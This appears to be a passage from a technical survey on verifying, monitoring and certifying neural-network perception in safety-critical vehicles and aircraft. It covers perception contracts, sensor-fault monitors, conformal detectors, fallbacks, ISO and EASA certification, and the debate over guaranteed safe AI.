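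Li and colleagues build contracts from samples. They fit one function to the network's typical estimate in each state and another to the size of its errors, and M(x) is a ball around the typical estimate. They can prove correctness with reachability analysis but can only estimate conformance. If a share p̂ of n samples lies inside the contract, the true share is at least p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ. Keeping the gap below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples.

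If 99% of those samples conform, the true share is at least 98%. At ten estimates per second, up to 12 estimates a minute could still fall outside the contract. The bound applies only if the system meets states and weather as often as they occur in the samples. It also assumes that the contract was chosen before the samples were drawn, but the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so fresh samples would give a cleaner test.

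When no contract is both conformant and correct, Li and colleagues narrow the range of starting states and environments until they find such a contract or a counterexample. They applied this method to an aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2,300 metres away and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. Both perception systems were far too large for network verification tools. The analysis can identify conditions that may make landing unsafe, such as a low sun, so that an operator could exclude them.

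### Using a contract while the system runs

A contract describes the possible estimates for each true state, but during operation the estimate is known and the possible true states must be inferred from it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore maps each estimate to its possible error, which the controller can take into account.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the preimage of a contract, which is the set of all true states that could have produced the current estimate. Their controller acts on the riskiest state in this set. For example, if a distance reading can be up to 0.1 too long or 0.05 too short, a reading of 0.45 means the true distance is between 0.35 and 0.5, and the controller would act as if the obstacle were 0.35 away.

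Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars whose adaptive cruise control relied on cameras, in rain, fog and clear weather. In 45 scenarios where the original system violated its safety requirement, the correction preserved safety in 33, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. They link the remaining 12 failures to states that their estimate of the preimage wrongly left out. They had trained a neural network to estimate the preimage from data, so the estimate was not guaranteed to contain the true state.

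A failed sensor could cause the same problem. If the distance sensor sticks at 1 when an obstacle is at 0.2, the contract in the example above implies a true distance of at least 0.9. Even the riskiest state consistent with that reading is harmless, so the car doesn't brake. This kind of correction helps with errors that the contract anticipates, but the system needs another way to detect when a sensor violates it.

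### Searching for failures

Some systems are too complicated to prove correct, even with the network left out. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) search for failures instead. They say one cannot expect to prove correctness for the systems they consider, which can include highly nonlinear or unknown dynamics.

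The method first simulates the system with a perfect classifier and then with one that is always wrong. If the system is safe with the first and unsafe with the second, the classifier's answers may decide the outcome. These cases form the "region of uncertainty", and the method searches only there for images that the real classifier gets wrong. In the braking loop, the region contains the states from which a collision is possible but not certain.

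A classifier that never detects the obstacle is the worst case for braking, but in other systems a classifier that is always wrong may be less dangerous than one that is wrong only at certain moments. For example, a car steering around an obstacle could pass safely on either side but hit it if the classifier's output changes partway through. In such cases, the region of uncertainty could leave out real failures.

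Dreossi and colleagues tested an emergency braking system that uses radar up to 30 metres and a camera beyond that. There are too many possible 1,000 by 600 pixel camera images to search, so they generated road scenes from three numbers: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness. They tried 1,000 combinations on each of two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3.

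AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road. At a starting distance of 45 metres, a missed car led to a collision at 27 miles per hour but not at 25. When the researchers moved the car to the side of the road in the 27 mph case, AlexNet recognised it and the system avoided the collision. Inception-v3 missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the system relies on radar at that distance.

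Unlike a test of the classifier alone, these results show which mistakes matter to the whole system. Like other kinds of testing, the search can't guarantee safety. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could support a proof if a verifier handled both simplified systems and another method covered the whole region of uncertainty, but leave this for future work.

### Checks on and between sensors

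A run-time monitor checks whether the requirement still holds. The simplest monitor checks that each reading lies in a plausible range. It has to run before preprocessing, because clipping can replace impossible values with plausible ones.

A rate check compares successive readings. At a speed of 0.5, the distance in the braking loop should fall by 0.05 per step, so a jump from 0.4 to 1 indicates a fault. If the sensor then stays at 1, the reading changes by 0 instead of −0.05. Ordinary sensor error may explain that difference, so the monitor has to store the first alarm.

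A monitor can also compare two sensors that measure the same distance. Suppose at least one is healthy, and a healthy sensor errs by at most e. If the readings differ by no more than t, neither reading is more than e + t above the true distance. The braking requirement therefore holds if e + t is less than 0.1. But two healthy sensors can differ by up to 2e, so t has to be at least 2e to avoid false alarms. Both conditions can hold only if 3e is less than 0.1.

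The braking requirement thus leads to a requirement on the sensors themselves, which must be accurate to within about 0.033. With e = 0.03 and t = 0.06, the monitor raises no false alarms and catches every dangerous over-reading by a single sensor:

| Fault in the distance reading | Range check | Rate check, tolerance 0.06 | Comparison with a healthy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value of 5, clipped to 1 | Caught before clipping | Caught | Caught |
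| Jumps from 0.4 to 1 and sticks | Missed | Caught at the jump | Caught |
| Drifts upward by 0.001 per step | Missed | Missed | Caught before the error reaches 0.1 |
| Both sensors drift together | Missed | Missed | Missed |

With sensors that err by up to 0.05, no threshold would work. The system could instead always use the smaller of the two readings, which is at most 0.05 above the true distance if one sensor is healthy. But a sensor stuck at 0 would then trigger the brakes on an empty road.

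### Finding which sensor failed

When two sensors disagree, the monitor can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which sensor is faulty. With three sensors, A, B and C, it can identify the faulty one if only one has failed. If A and C agree and B differs from both, B must be faulty. But if two sensors may have failed, A and C could be wrong in the same way.

Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if its checks always identify the faulty parts when there are at most κ faults. This requires each set of up to κ faults to produce different check results from every other. Their driving system compared the obstacles reported by the camera, lidar, radar and fusion algorithm. For each pair, separate tests checked whether the number, positions and types of obstacles agreed, which gave 18 tests for 16 possible failures.

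With fully reliable tests, the system could identify any five simultaneous failures. If a test may give the wrong result when everything it checks has failed, the number drops to three. Under the weakest assumptions considered about the tests, it drops to zero. The simplest test compares only the number of obstacles, so if the camera misses one car and the radar misses another, the numbers match and the test passes.

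In the simulated scenarios, raising an alarm whenever any test failed was 89% accurate at detecting whether a fault existed. Identifying the faults was harder. The method that best balanced finding faults with avoiding false reports found about 67% of them, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real. The researchers sampled each drive every 0.3 seconds and randomly divided the samples between training and testing, so the trained methods may do worse on new scenes.

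The monitor was also tested on one new scene, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it. Because those two sensors agreed, the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten further runs in different light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average of 7.54 seconds' warning.

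### Learned detectors and conformal p-values

A system whose only sensor is a camera cannot compare its images with another sensor's readings, but it can check whether they resemble its training data. Koutsoukos describes two kinds of detector for this in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The first, an autoencoder, compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, which usually works worse for unfamiliar images. The second maps familiar images close to a central point and measures how far a new image lands from it. Both produce a score α that is higher for less familiar images.

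Conformal prediction turns this score into a decision with a known false-alarm rate. The engineer sets aside n healthy readings that the detector did not train on and computes their scores. The p-value of a new reading is

p = (1 + the number of these n scores that are at least α) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most a threshold ε. Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and four are at least as high as the new one. Then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005, and a monitor with a 1% threshold raises an alarm.

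If the new reading is healthy and comes from the same source as the calibration readings, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most ε, even if the detector is poor. Formally, the readings must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

Koutsoukos's slides leave out both "+1" terms in the formula. With 100 calibration readings and a 1% threshold, the shorter formula also raises an alarm when one calibration score is higher than the new reading's score. This nearly doubles the false-alarm probability, to 2/101. The difference is negligible with thousands of calibration readings.

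Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a sensor that delivers ten readings per second, because 600 healthy readings per minute would produce about six false alarms. To reduce this to one per hour, the engineer would need a threshold of 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 calibration readings, because p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1) with n calibration readings.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration readings, the real false-alarm rate has about a 5% chance of exceeding 3%, or 18 false alarms per minute.

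Combining several readings can help distinguish a lasting fault from a chance alarm. One method starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each reading, where p is the reading's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If the p-values of healthy readings are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Koutsoukos uses a related score, called a martingale, that averages over many versions of this formula.

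However, successive camera images are not independent. One unusual but harmless scene can produce many low p-values in a row, and Koutsoukos notes that the score could then keep growing even for familiar inputs. One of his detectors uses only a short window of recent images and treats them as exchangeable. This is reasonable if the images differ by little more than noise, but the detector no longer gives a strict guarantee.

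### What these detectors can miss

The conformal guarantee doesn't limit the number of missed faults. A detector that gave every image a random score would have the same 1% false-alarm rate but would catch only 1% of faults.

Engineers have to measure how many faults a detector catches. Koutsoukos reports a test on airport images from Boeing, with a detector trained on pictures of aircraft and ground vehicles and people as the unfamiliar class. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, so a random image of a person scored higher than a random familiar image about 85% of the time. The detection rate can still be low at a strict threshold. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 20% of the unfamiliar images.

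People at an airport are also a poor substitute for broken sensors. Antonante and colleagues' rates come from a simulator. Evidence from the road is less encouraging, because Tesla's software failed to detect poor visibility in time in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, but those crashes can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

In 2022, Fang and others proved that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably in some settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Faulty sensor readings often overlap with healthy ones. For example, a failed distance sensor may read 0.35 instead of 0.2, but a healthy sensor can also read 0.35. Fang and others also found conditions under which learning is possible, so their result doesn't rule out detectors for a narrower set of faults.

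Yucen Lily Li and others argued in 2025 that many popular detectors don't directly test whether an input is unfamiliar, because they rely on the uncertainty or internal features of a classifier trained only on familiar classes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what distinguishes the two, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a dog. It may also be unsure about an ordinary animal that looks a little like both. In their view, larger models and more data don't solve this problem.

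An autoencoder avoids part of this criticism because it learns to reproduce images instead of separating classes, but according to the critique, generative models have limits of their own. The braking system only requires a check on whether a distance reading might be 0.1 or more too long, so testing for that directly may be better than detecting unusual inputs. Comparing two sensors can reveal such an error even when the faulty reading looks ordinary. The comparison also isn't triggered by unusual conditions that don't affect the distance reading, such as slightly heavier rain than in the training images.

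### A fallback that can act in time

An alarm makes the system safer only if the system has a safe fallback. The fallback must not depend on the failed sensor, and the engineer has to know which states it works from. In the braking loop, the fallback could be to brake fully regardless of the distance reading, which prevents a collision only if the car still has room to stop.

The monitor must therefore raise an alarm within a limited number of steps. From d = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the car can lose only four steps, so a monitor that needs five faulty readings to raise an alarm is too slow, even if it detects every fault.

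Reducing false alarms usually delays detection. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only after two successive p-values of at most 0.01. If the p-values were independent, false alarms would fall from six per minute to about one every 17 minutes, but detection would take one extra step. Real readings are correlated, so the improvement would probably be smaller. False alarms matter because the fallback can be dangerous too. For example, repeated emergency stops on a motorway could cause the collisions that the monitor is meant to prevent.

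A real car travelling at speed v needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop, where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the value used in Antonante and colleagues' simulation, a car at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres. If fog limits the cameras' range to 40 metres, the car can stop in time only below about 19 metres per second, or 69 kilometres per hour. A monitor that detects the fog could therefore lower the car's maximum speed before any obstacle appears.

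The same backward analysis that finds dangerous states can calculate such deadlines for other systems, as Lin and colleagues did for their lunar rover. Some systems have no simple fallback, however. An aircraft about to land can't just stop as a taxiing one can, so it would need a proven way to climb away or land without its cameras.

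## What a proof guarantees when the safe inputs are not fully specified

A proof about a trained component applies only to the set of inputs X that an engineer chose. In the braking example, suppose an engineer adds a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(d − 0.4), to the network. The neuron outputs 0 throughout the expected set, where d is at most 0.4, so it doesn't change the network's output there, whatever its weight. With a weight of 100, the system brakes at every distance reading above 0.4, but with a weight of −100, it doesn't brake at any reading of 0.41 or more. The proof that the system brakes throughout the expected set is valid for both networks.

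Urban and Miné expect verification tools to make their assumptions explicit, because engineers have to check them by other means. In conventional avionics, other tools do much of this checking. Engineers use Frama-C to prove properties of individual functions, assuming that the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows, and use Astrée to prove that assumption. CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, ensures that the results also hold for the binary code. No comparable tool can prove that a camera will deliver only images from the set X.

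### Four kinds of guarantee

An engineer who can't list all the safe inputs can respond in four ways, and each gives a different guarantee.

| Response | Guarantee in the braking example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a weaker property over the whole sensor range | A shorter distance reading or a higher speed reading never releases the brakes | A fault makes the distance reading too long |
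| Prove the full property for a list of faults | The system brakes for every obstacle in the expected set if the distance bias is at most 0.05 | A fault that is not on the list |
| Certify part of the sensor range and report the rest | The system brakes at every distance reading below 0.2 | A reading outside that part, or a false reading inside it |
| Bound the probability of failure under a stated distribution | After 3,000 random simulated faults without a failure, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence | Real faults follow a different distribution |

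The weaker property in the first row follows from the preimage. The system brakes exactly when d is below 0.6 and v is above d − 0.2, and lowering d or raising v keeps both conditions true. Like immunity to a failed sensor, this property can be stated without deciding what the system should do at readings that make no physical sense. The engineer has to state the property for the braking decision rather than the output y, because y doesn't follow the same rule. At d = 0.8, raising v from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers y from −0.1 to −0.4.

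A proof that covers a list of faults does not cover faults missing from the list. One way to check the list is to have several teams each write one independently. The National Academies recommend this for requirements in general and regard good agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 80 faults, another lists 90, and 72 appear on both lists. The second team found 72 of the first team's 80 faults, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all faults, there are 100 in total, and the combined list of 98 lacks two. However, engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same faults, so the real number missing is probably higher.

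Certifying part of the range, as Libra does when it reports the boxes it finished, lets a monitor check exactly whether a reading lies in a certified box during operation. The monitor only has to compare a few numbers, whereas a learned detector can only estimate whether an image is unfamiliar. The check can't show whether the reading is true. If a distance sensor reads 0.1 on an empty road, the reading passes the check and the car brakes unnecessarily.

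A network's probability of failure can change greatly when conditions change. Suppose one test image in 10,000 has severe glare, and the network fails on half of those. Glare then adds only 0.005 percentage points to the measured failure rate. On a westbound commute where 5% of the images have severe glare, it adds 2.5 percentage points, which is 500 times as much. The false-alarm guarantee of conformal p-values can also fail when conditions change.

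### Why a share of the input range is not a probability

Tools that certify part of a sensor range usually report the size of that part as a percentage of the range's volume. A result of "96% certified" implies a 4% chance of trouble only if readings are spread evenly over the range.

The two sensors in the earlier example measure the same distance and never differ by more than 0.02 when healthy, so the healthy pairs fill about 4% of the square of possible pairs. Because all of normal operation falls within that 4%, a certificate for the other 96% would cover no healthy readings.

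Faults can be even more concentrated. If the distance sensor sticks at 1, every reading lies on one edge of the sensor range, and an edge has no area. A certificate that left out only this edge would cover 100% of the area but none of the readings during the fault.

The percentage also depends on how the input is encoded. In the braking example, the brakes stay off at every distance reading of 0.6 or more, which is 40% of the range. If the interface delivered the square of the distance instead, the same readings would run from 0.36 to 1 and cover 64% of the range. An engineer could adjust the network to accept squared distances, and the vehicle would behave exactly as before.

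Percentages of volume become almost meaningless when there are many inputs. A set that includes the middle 90% of each input's range contains 81% of the total volume for two inputs and about 4% for 30. For the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, it contains a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹.

To estimate the risk, an engineer needs to know how often faults occur, how long they last and what the vehicle encounters in that time. Suppose that once every 10,000 hours the distance sensor sticks at 1, nobody notices for an hour, and the car meets ten near obstacles in that hour. The car will then fail to brake ten times in 10,000 hours, or once every 1,000 hours on average, whatever the size of the dangerous set.

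### When no controller can be right

Some failures remain possible however good the network is. A distance sensor stuck at 1 in front of an obstacle gives the same reading as a healthy one on a clear road, so any network that receives only that reading is wrong in at least one of the two situations.

The argument applies to any system. Let A(x) be the set of acceptable actions in the true state x, and let R(x) again be the set of readings that the fault model allows in that state. When the controller receives a reading r, the true state could be any x for which R(x) contains r. A controller that uses only the current reading can be right in every case if and only if, for each reading, some action is acceptable in all the states that could have produced that reading. The controller can choose such an action whenever one exists, and if a reading has none, every choice is wrong in at least one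 of the states that could have produced it.

Comparing states two at a time isn't enough. Suppose an object blocks one of three lanes and a failed camera can't show which. For any two possible positions of the object, one lane is free in both, but no lane is free in all three.

More training data or a larger network can't solve this problem, and neither can a random choice. If the system brakes with probability p at a reading of 1, it fails with probability 1 − p in front of an obstacle and with probability p on a clear road. The two failure probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

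Urban and Miné's call to verify behaviour "under all circumstances" can therefore refer to the network alone or to the whole system. An engineer can in principle prove what the network outputs at every reading in the sensor range, including d = 1. But it may be impossible to make the whole system safe in all circumstances, because the readings don't contain enough information. This limits what Urban and Miné's proposal can achieve for a vehicle, but doesn't refute it, because they were writing about the behaviour of models.

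The system can sometimes avoid the problem by using more information. If the controller stores earlier readings, a jump from 0.4 to 1 reveals the fault. But if the sensor has been stuck at 1 since the car started, the whole sequence of readings matches the sequence from an empty road.

A second distance sensor helps, but if one reads 1 and the other reads 0.2, the system still can't determine whether to brake.

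The system can also act to get more information. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. With the half-second delay and the deceleration of 6 metres per second squared used earlier, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop, so it has to decide within a third of a second. At 20 metres per second, it needs about 43 metres and has 2.8 seconds to decide.

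If none of this separates the two states, the engineer has to choose which error to risk. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, braking is the better choice when the probability of an obstacle, given the readings, is above about 0.1%. The engineer has to estimate that probability from data about faults and roads, because it can't be derived from a proof about the network.

### Whether a safe default always exists

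One reply to this argument is that the system can always do something safe when in doubt, such as stop. This is often true of slow machines. A warehouse robot that stops unnecessarily usually causes only a delay, so stopping is acceptable whether or not there is an obstacle.

On a motorway, stopping can cause a collision. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second loses all its cameras and can't distinguish between two situations:

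- A stationary obstacle is 100 metres ahead, and nobody is behind. After the half-second delay, the car has 85 metres left, so it has to brake at 5.3 metres per second squared or more.
- The road ahead is clear, but another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. If its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, that car needs 120 metres to stop. The car in front then has to use more than 90 metres, so it has to brake at less than 5 metres per second squared.

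No constant deceleration is safe in both situations. At 20 metres per second with the same distances, any constant deceleration from 2.3 to 5.9 metres per second squared would be safe in both. Whether a safe default exists can therefore depend on the car's speed, so the car has to slow down before the cameras fail.

Aircraft are a harder case because they can't stop in the air. A landing aircraft whose camera fails can climb away only if it has enough height, thrust and fuel. If low sun caused the failure and the aircraft has fuel for another 30 minutes, the sun may set before the next attempt, but a cracked lens will cause the same problem on the second approach.

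So the safety of a default has to be proved. Backward analysis can compute the states from which the fallback, using only the sensors that still work, is certain to reach a safe end. The normal controller then has to keep the system within those states.

### How certification handles the gap

Regulators and standards bodies usually limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A driving system's domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather. The domain covers driving conditions but not sensor readings, so a broken sensor can produce an input that nobody anticipated while the vehicle is still inside the domain.

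The vehicle also needs sensors to tell whether it is inside the domain. The National Academies warn that a check that relies on a learned component will make errors too. For instance, a blinded camera cannot reliably measure visibility.

#### Road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the hazards of road vehicles between two main standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that have no such faults but still behave dangerously, for instance because they can't perceive their surroundings correctly. It mentions machine learning as a technology for which these problems are particularly relevant.

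A distance sensor that sticks because of a broken wire therefore falls under ISO 26262, while a working camera blinded by the sun falls under ISO 21448. The distinction helps companies organise the work, but the network receives only the reading, not its cause. If a failed camera and a blinded one both deliver a white image, the network responds the same way to both. An engineer who verifies the network needs to combine the readings from both kinds of hazard into one input set.

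ISO 21448 has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. Engineers verify sensing, planning and actuation in the known ones, and evaluate the remaining risk from the unknown ones. They can gather evidence by running long-term vehicle tests and monitoring incidents after release. The aim is "the absence of unreasonable risk", a lower standard than safety in all circumstances. A proof can strengthen the case that a system is safe in a known scenario, but it can't show how many unknown scenarios remain.

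The 2022 edition is still current. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026. The draft's scope still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies both standards to AI. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, which would include a learned detector for faulty images. According to the document, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Instead, each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case linking safety claims to evidence, and re-evaluate it during operation.

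This approach allows all four kinds of guarantee, but it leaves the choice of input set to each project. Two companies could therefore follow the same guidance and verify very different sets of readings.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October, ISO registered a project for the first part of a new series of full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. This part will define terms and concepts.

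#### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence about how a model was trained and tested. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. An authority would then have reason to ask about failed sensors, although the paper doesn't list them.

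According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center, EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the component's operational design domain, with no critical gaps. They argue that this is hard to do with existing methods when the domain has many parameters. If ten parameters, such as altitude, visibility and sun angle, are each divided into ten ranges, there are ten billion combinations. Testing one combination per second would take about 317 years, and one test per combination would still not cover every value within it. A proof could cover every value, but only if the network and the environment model are simple enough to analyse.

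*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. An applicant could therefore propose a formal proof, but would have to persuade the agency that the proof covers an adequate set of inputs.

EASA is still developing its framework. It published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and proposed a third on 3 June 2026, accepting comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.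 EASA's September paper mentions only the first proposal.

#### The US National Academies

The National Academies' 2025 report, a research agenda with no regulatory force, is blunter than the standards. It concludes that today's learned components are not good enough for safety-critical use, partly because their statistical basis gives too little weight to rare events. It calls for components that maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain.

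The report also describes the disturbances that formal methods can certify as highly restrictive, and states that the methods don't scale to large, deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. The results of the 2026 competition for verification tools only partly support this. Some tools handled networks with millions of parameters, but the easiest cases had few varying inputs, and no benchmark modelled a broken sensor.

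Testing is also limited. According to the report, a test of a novelty detector assumes that its unfamiliar objects represent those the system will meet later, and nobody can check this before deployment. New kinds of vehicle or obstacle can also appear inside the operating domain. The report therefore recommends that developers collect such cases during operation and retrain the system. A retrained network is a different function, so developers have to repeat any proof they made about the original network.

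### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same problem arises in a wider debate about whether proofs could make much more capable AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and others, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote some of the studies described earlier, also co-wrote this paper.

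The braking loop is a small example of this approach. Its world model consists of the dynamics F and the possible readings R(x), and its specification is that the car never hits the obstacle. R(x) has to include all uncertainty about the sensor.

Andrew Dickson criticised such proposals in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that many of the threats people worry about involve parts of the physical world too complex to model precisely enough. Engineers would also need accurate data about the starting conditions, which they often can't get.

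Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that a proof holds only relative to the world model. One of their answers is that the model can allow a range of possible behaviours, and a monitor can switch the system to a safe fallback if observations contradict the model. This is the same strategy as a fault model with a run-time monitor, so it has the same weaknesses. The monitor can't detect a fault that looks like normal operation, and the fallback may not be safe.

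Evidence from smaller systems partly supports each side. Lin and colleagues could prove that a simulated taxiing aircraft stays on the runway because they had measured bounds on its camera errors. In Ivanov and colleagues' experiment, reflective surfaces produced lidar readings that the model didn't include, and two controllers with valid proofs crashed in most of their runs. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that real-world validation was persistently limited, so there is little data on how often a verified system meets conditions that its model leaves out.

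Specifications are also hard to write. The National Academies note that it is unclear how to express formally that an image contains a car. A world model for a camera would need such a definition, or a simulator in its place.

The value of a proof also depends on how sure engineers can be that the world model holds. If the system is safe whenever the model holds, the probability of harm is at most the probability that the model fails. Aviation authorities generally require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the model fails this rarely, engineers would need about three billion hours without a violation, or more than 340,000 years on one aircraft. Redundant sensors can reduce the testing needed, but only if engineers can show that the sensors fail independently.

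A more cautious world model has a larger R(x), which is more likely to contain the readings that a real sensor delivers. But a larger R(x) also lets more true states share the same reading, so it is less likely that one action is safe in all of them. In the braking example, the proof succeeds if the distance bias is at most 0.05 and fails if it can reach 0.1.
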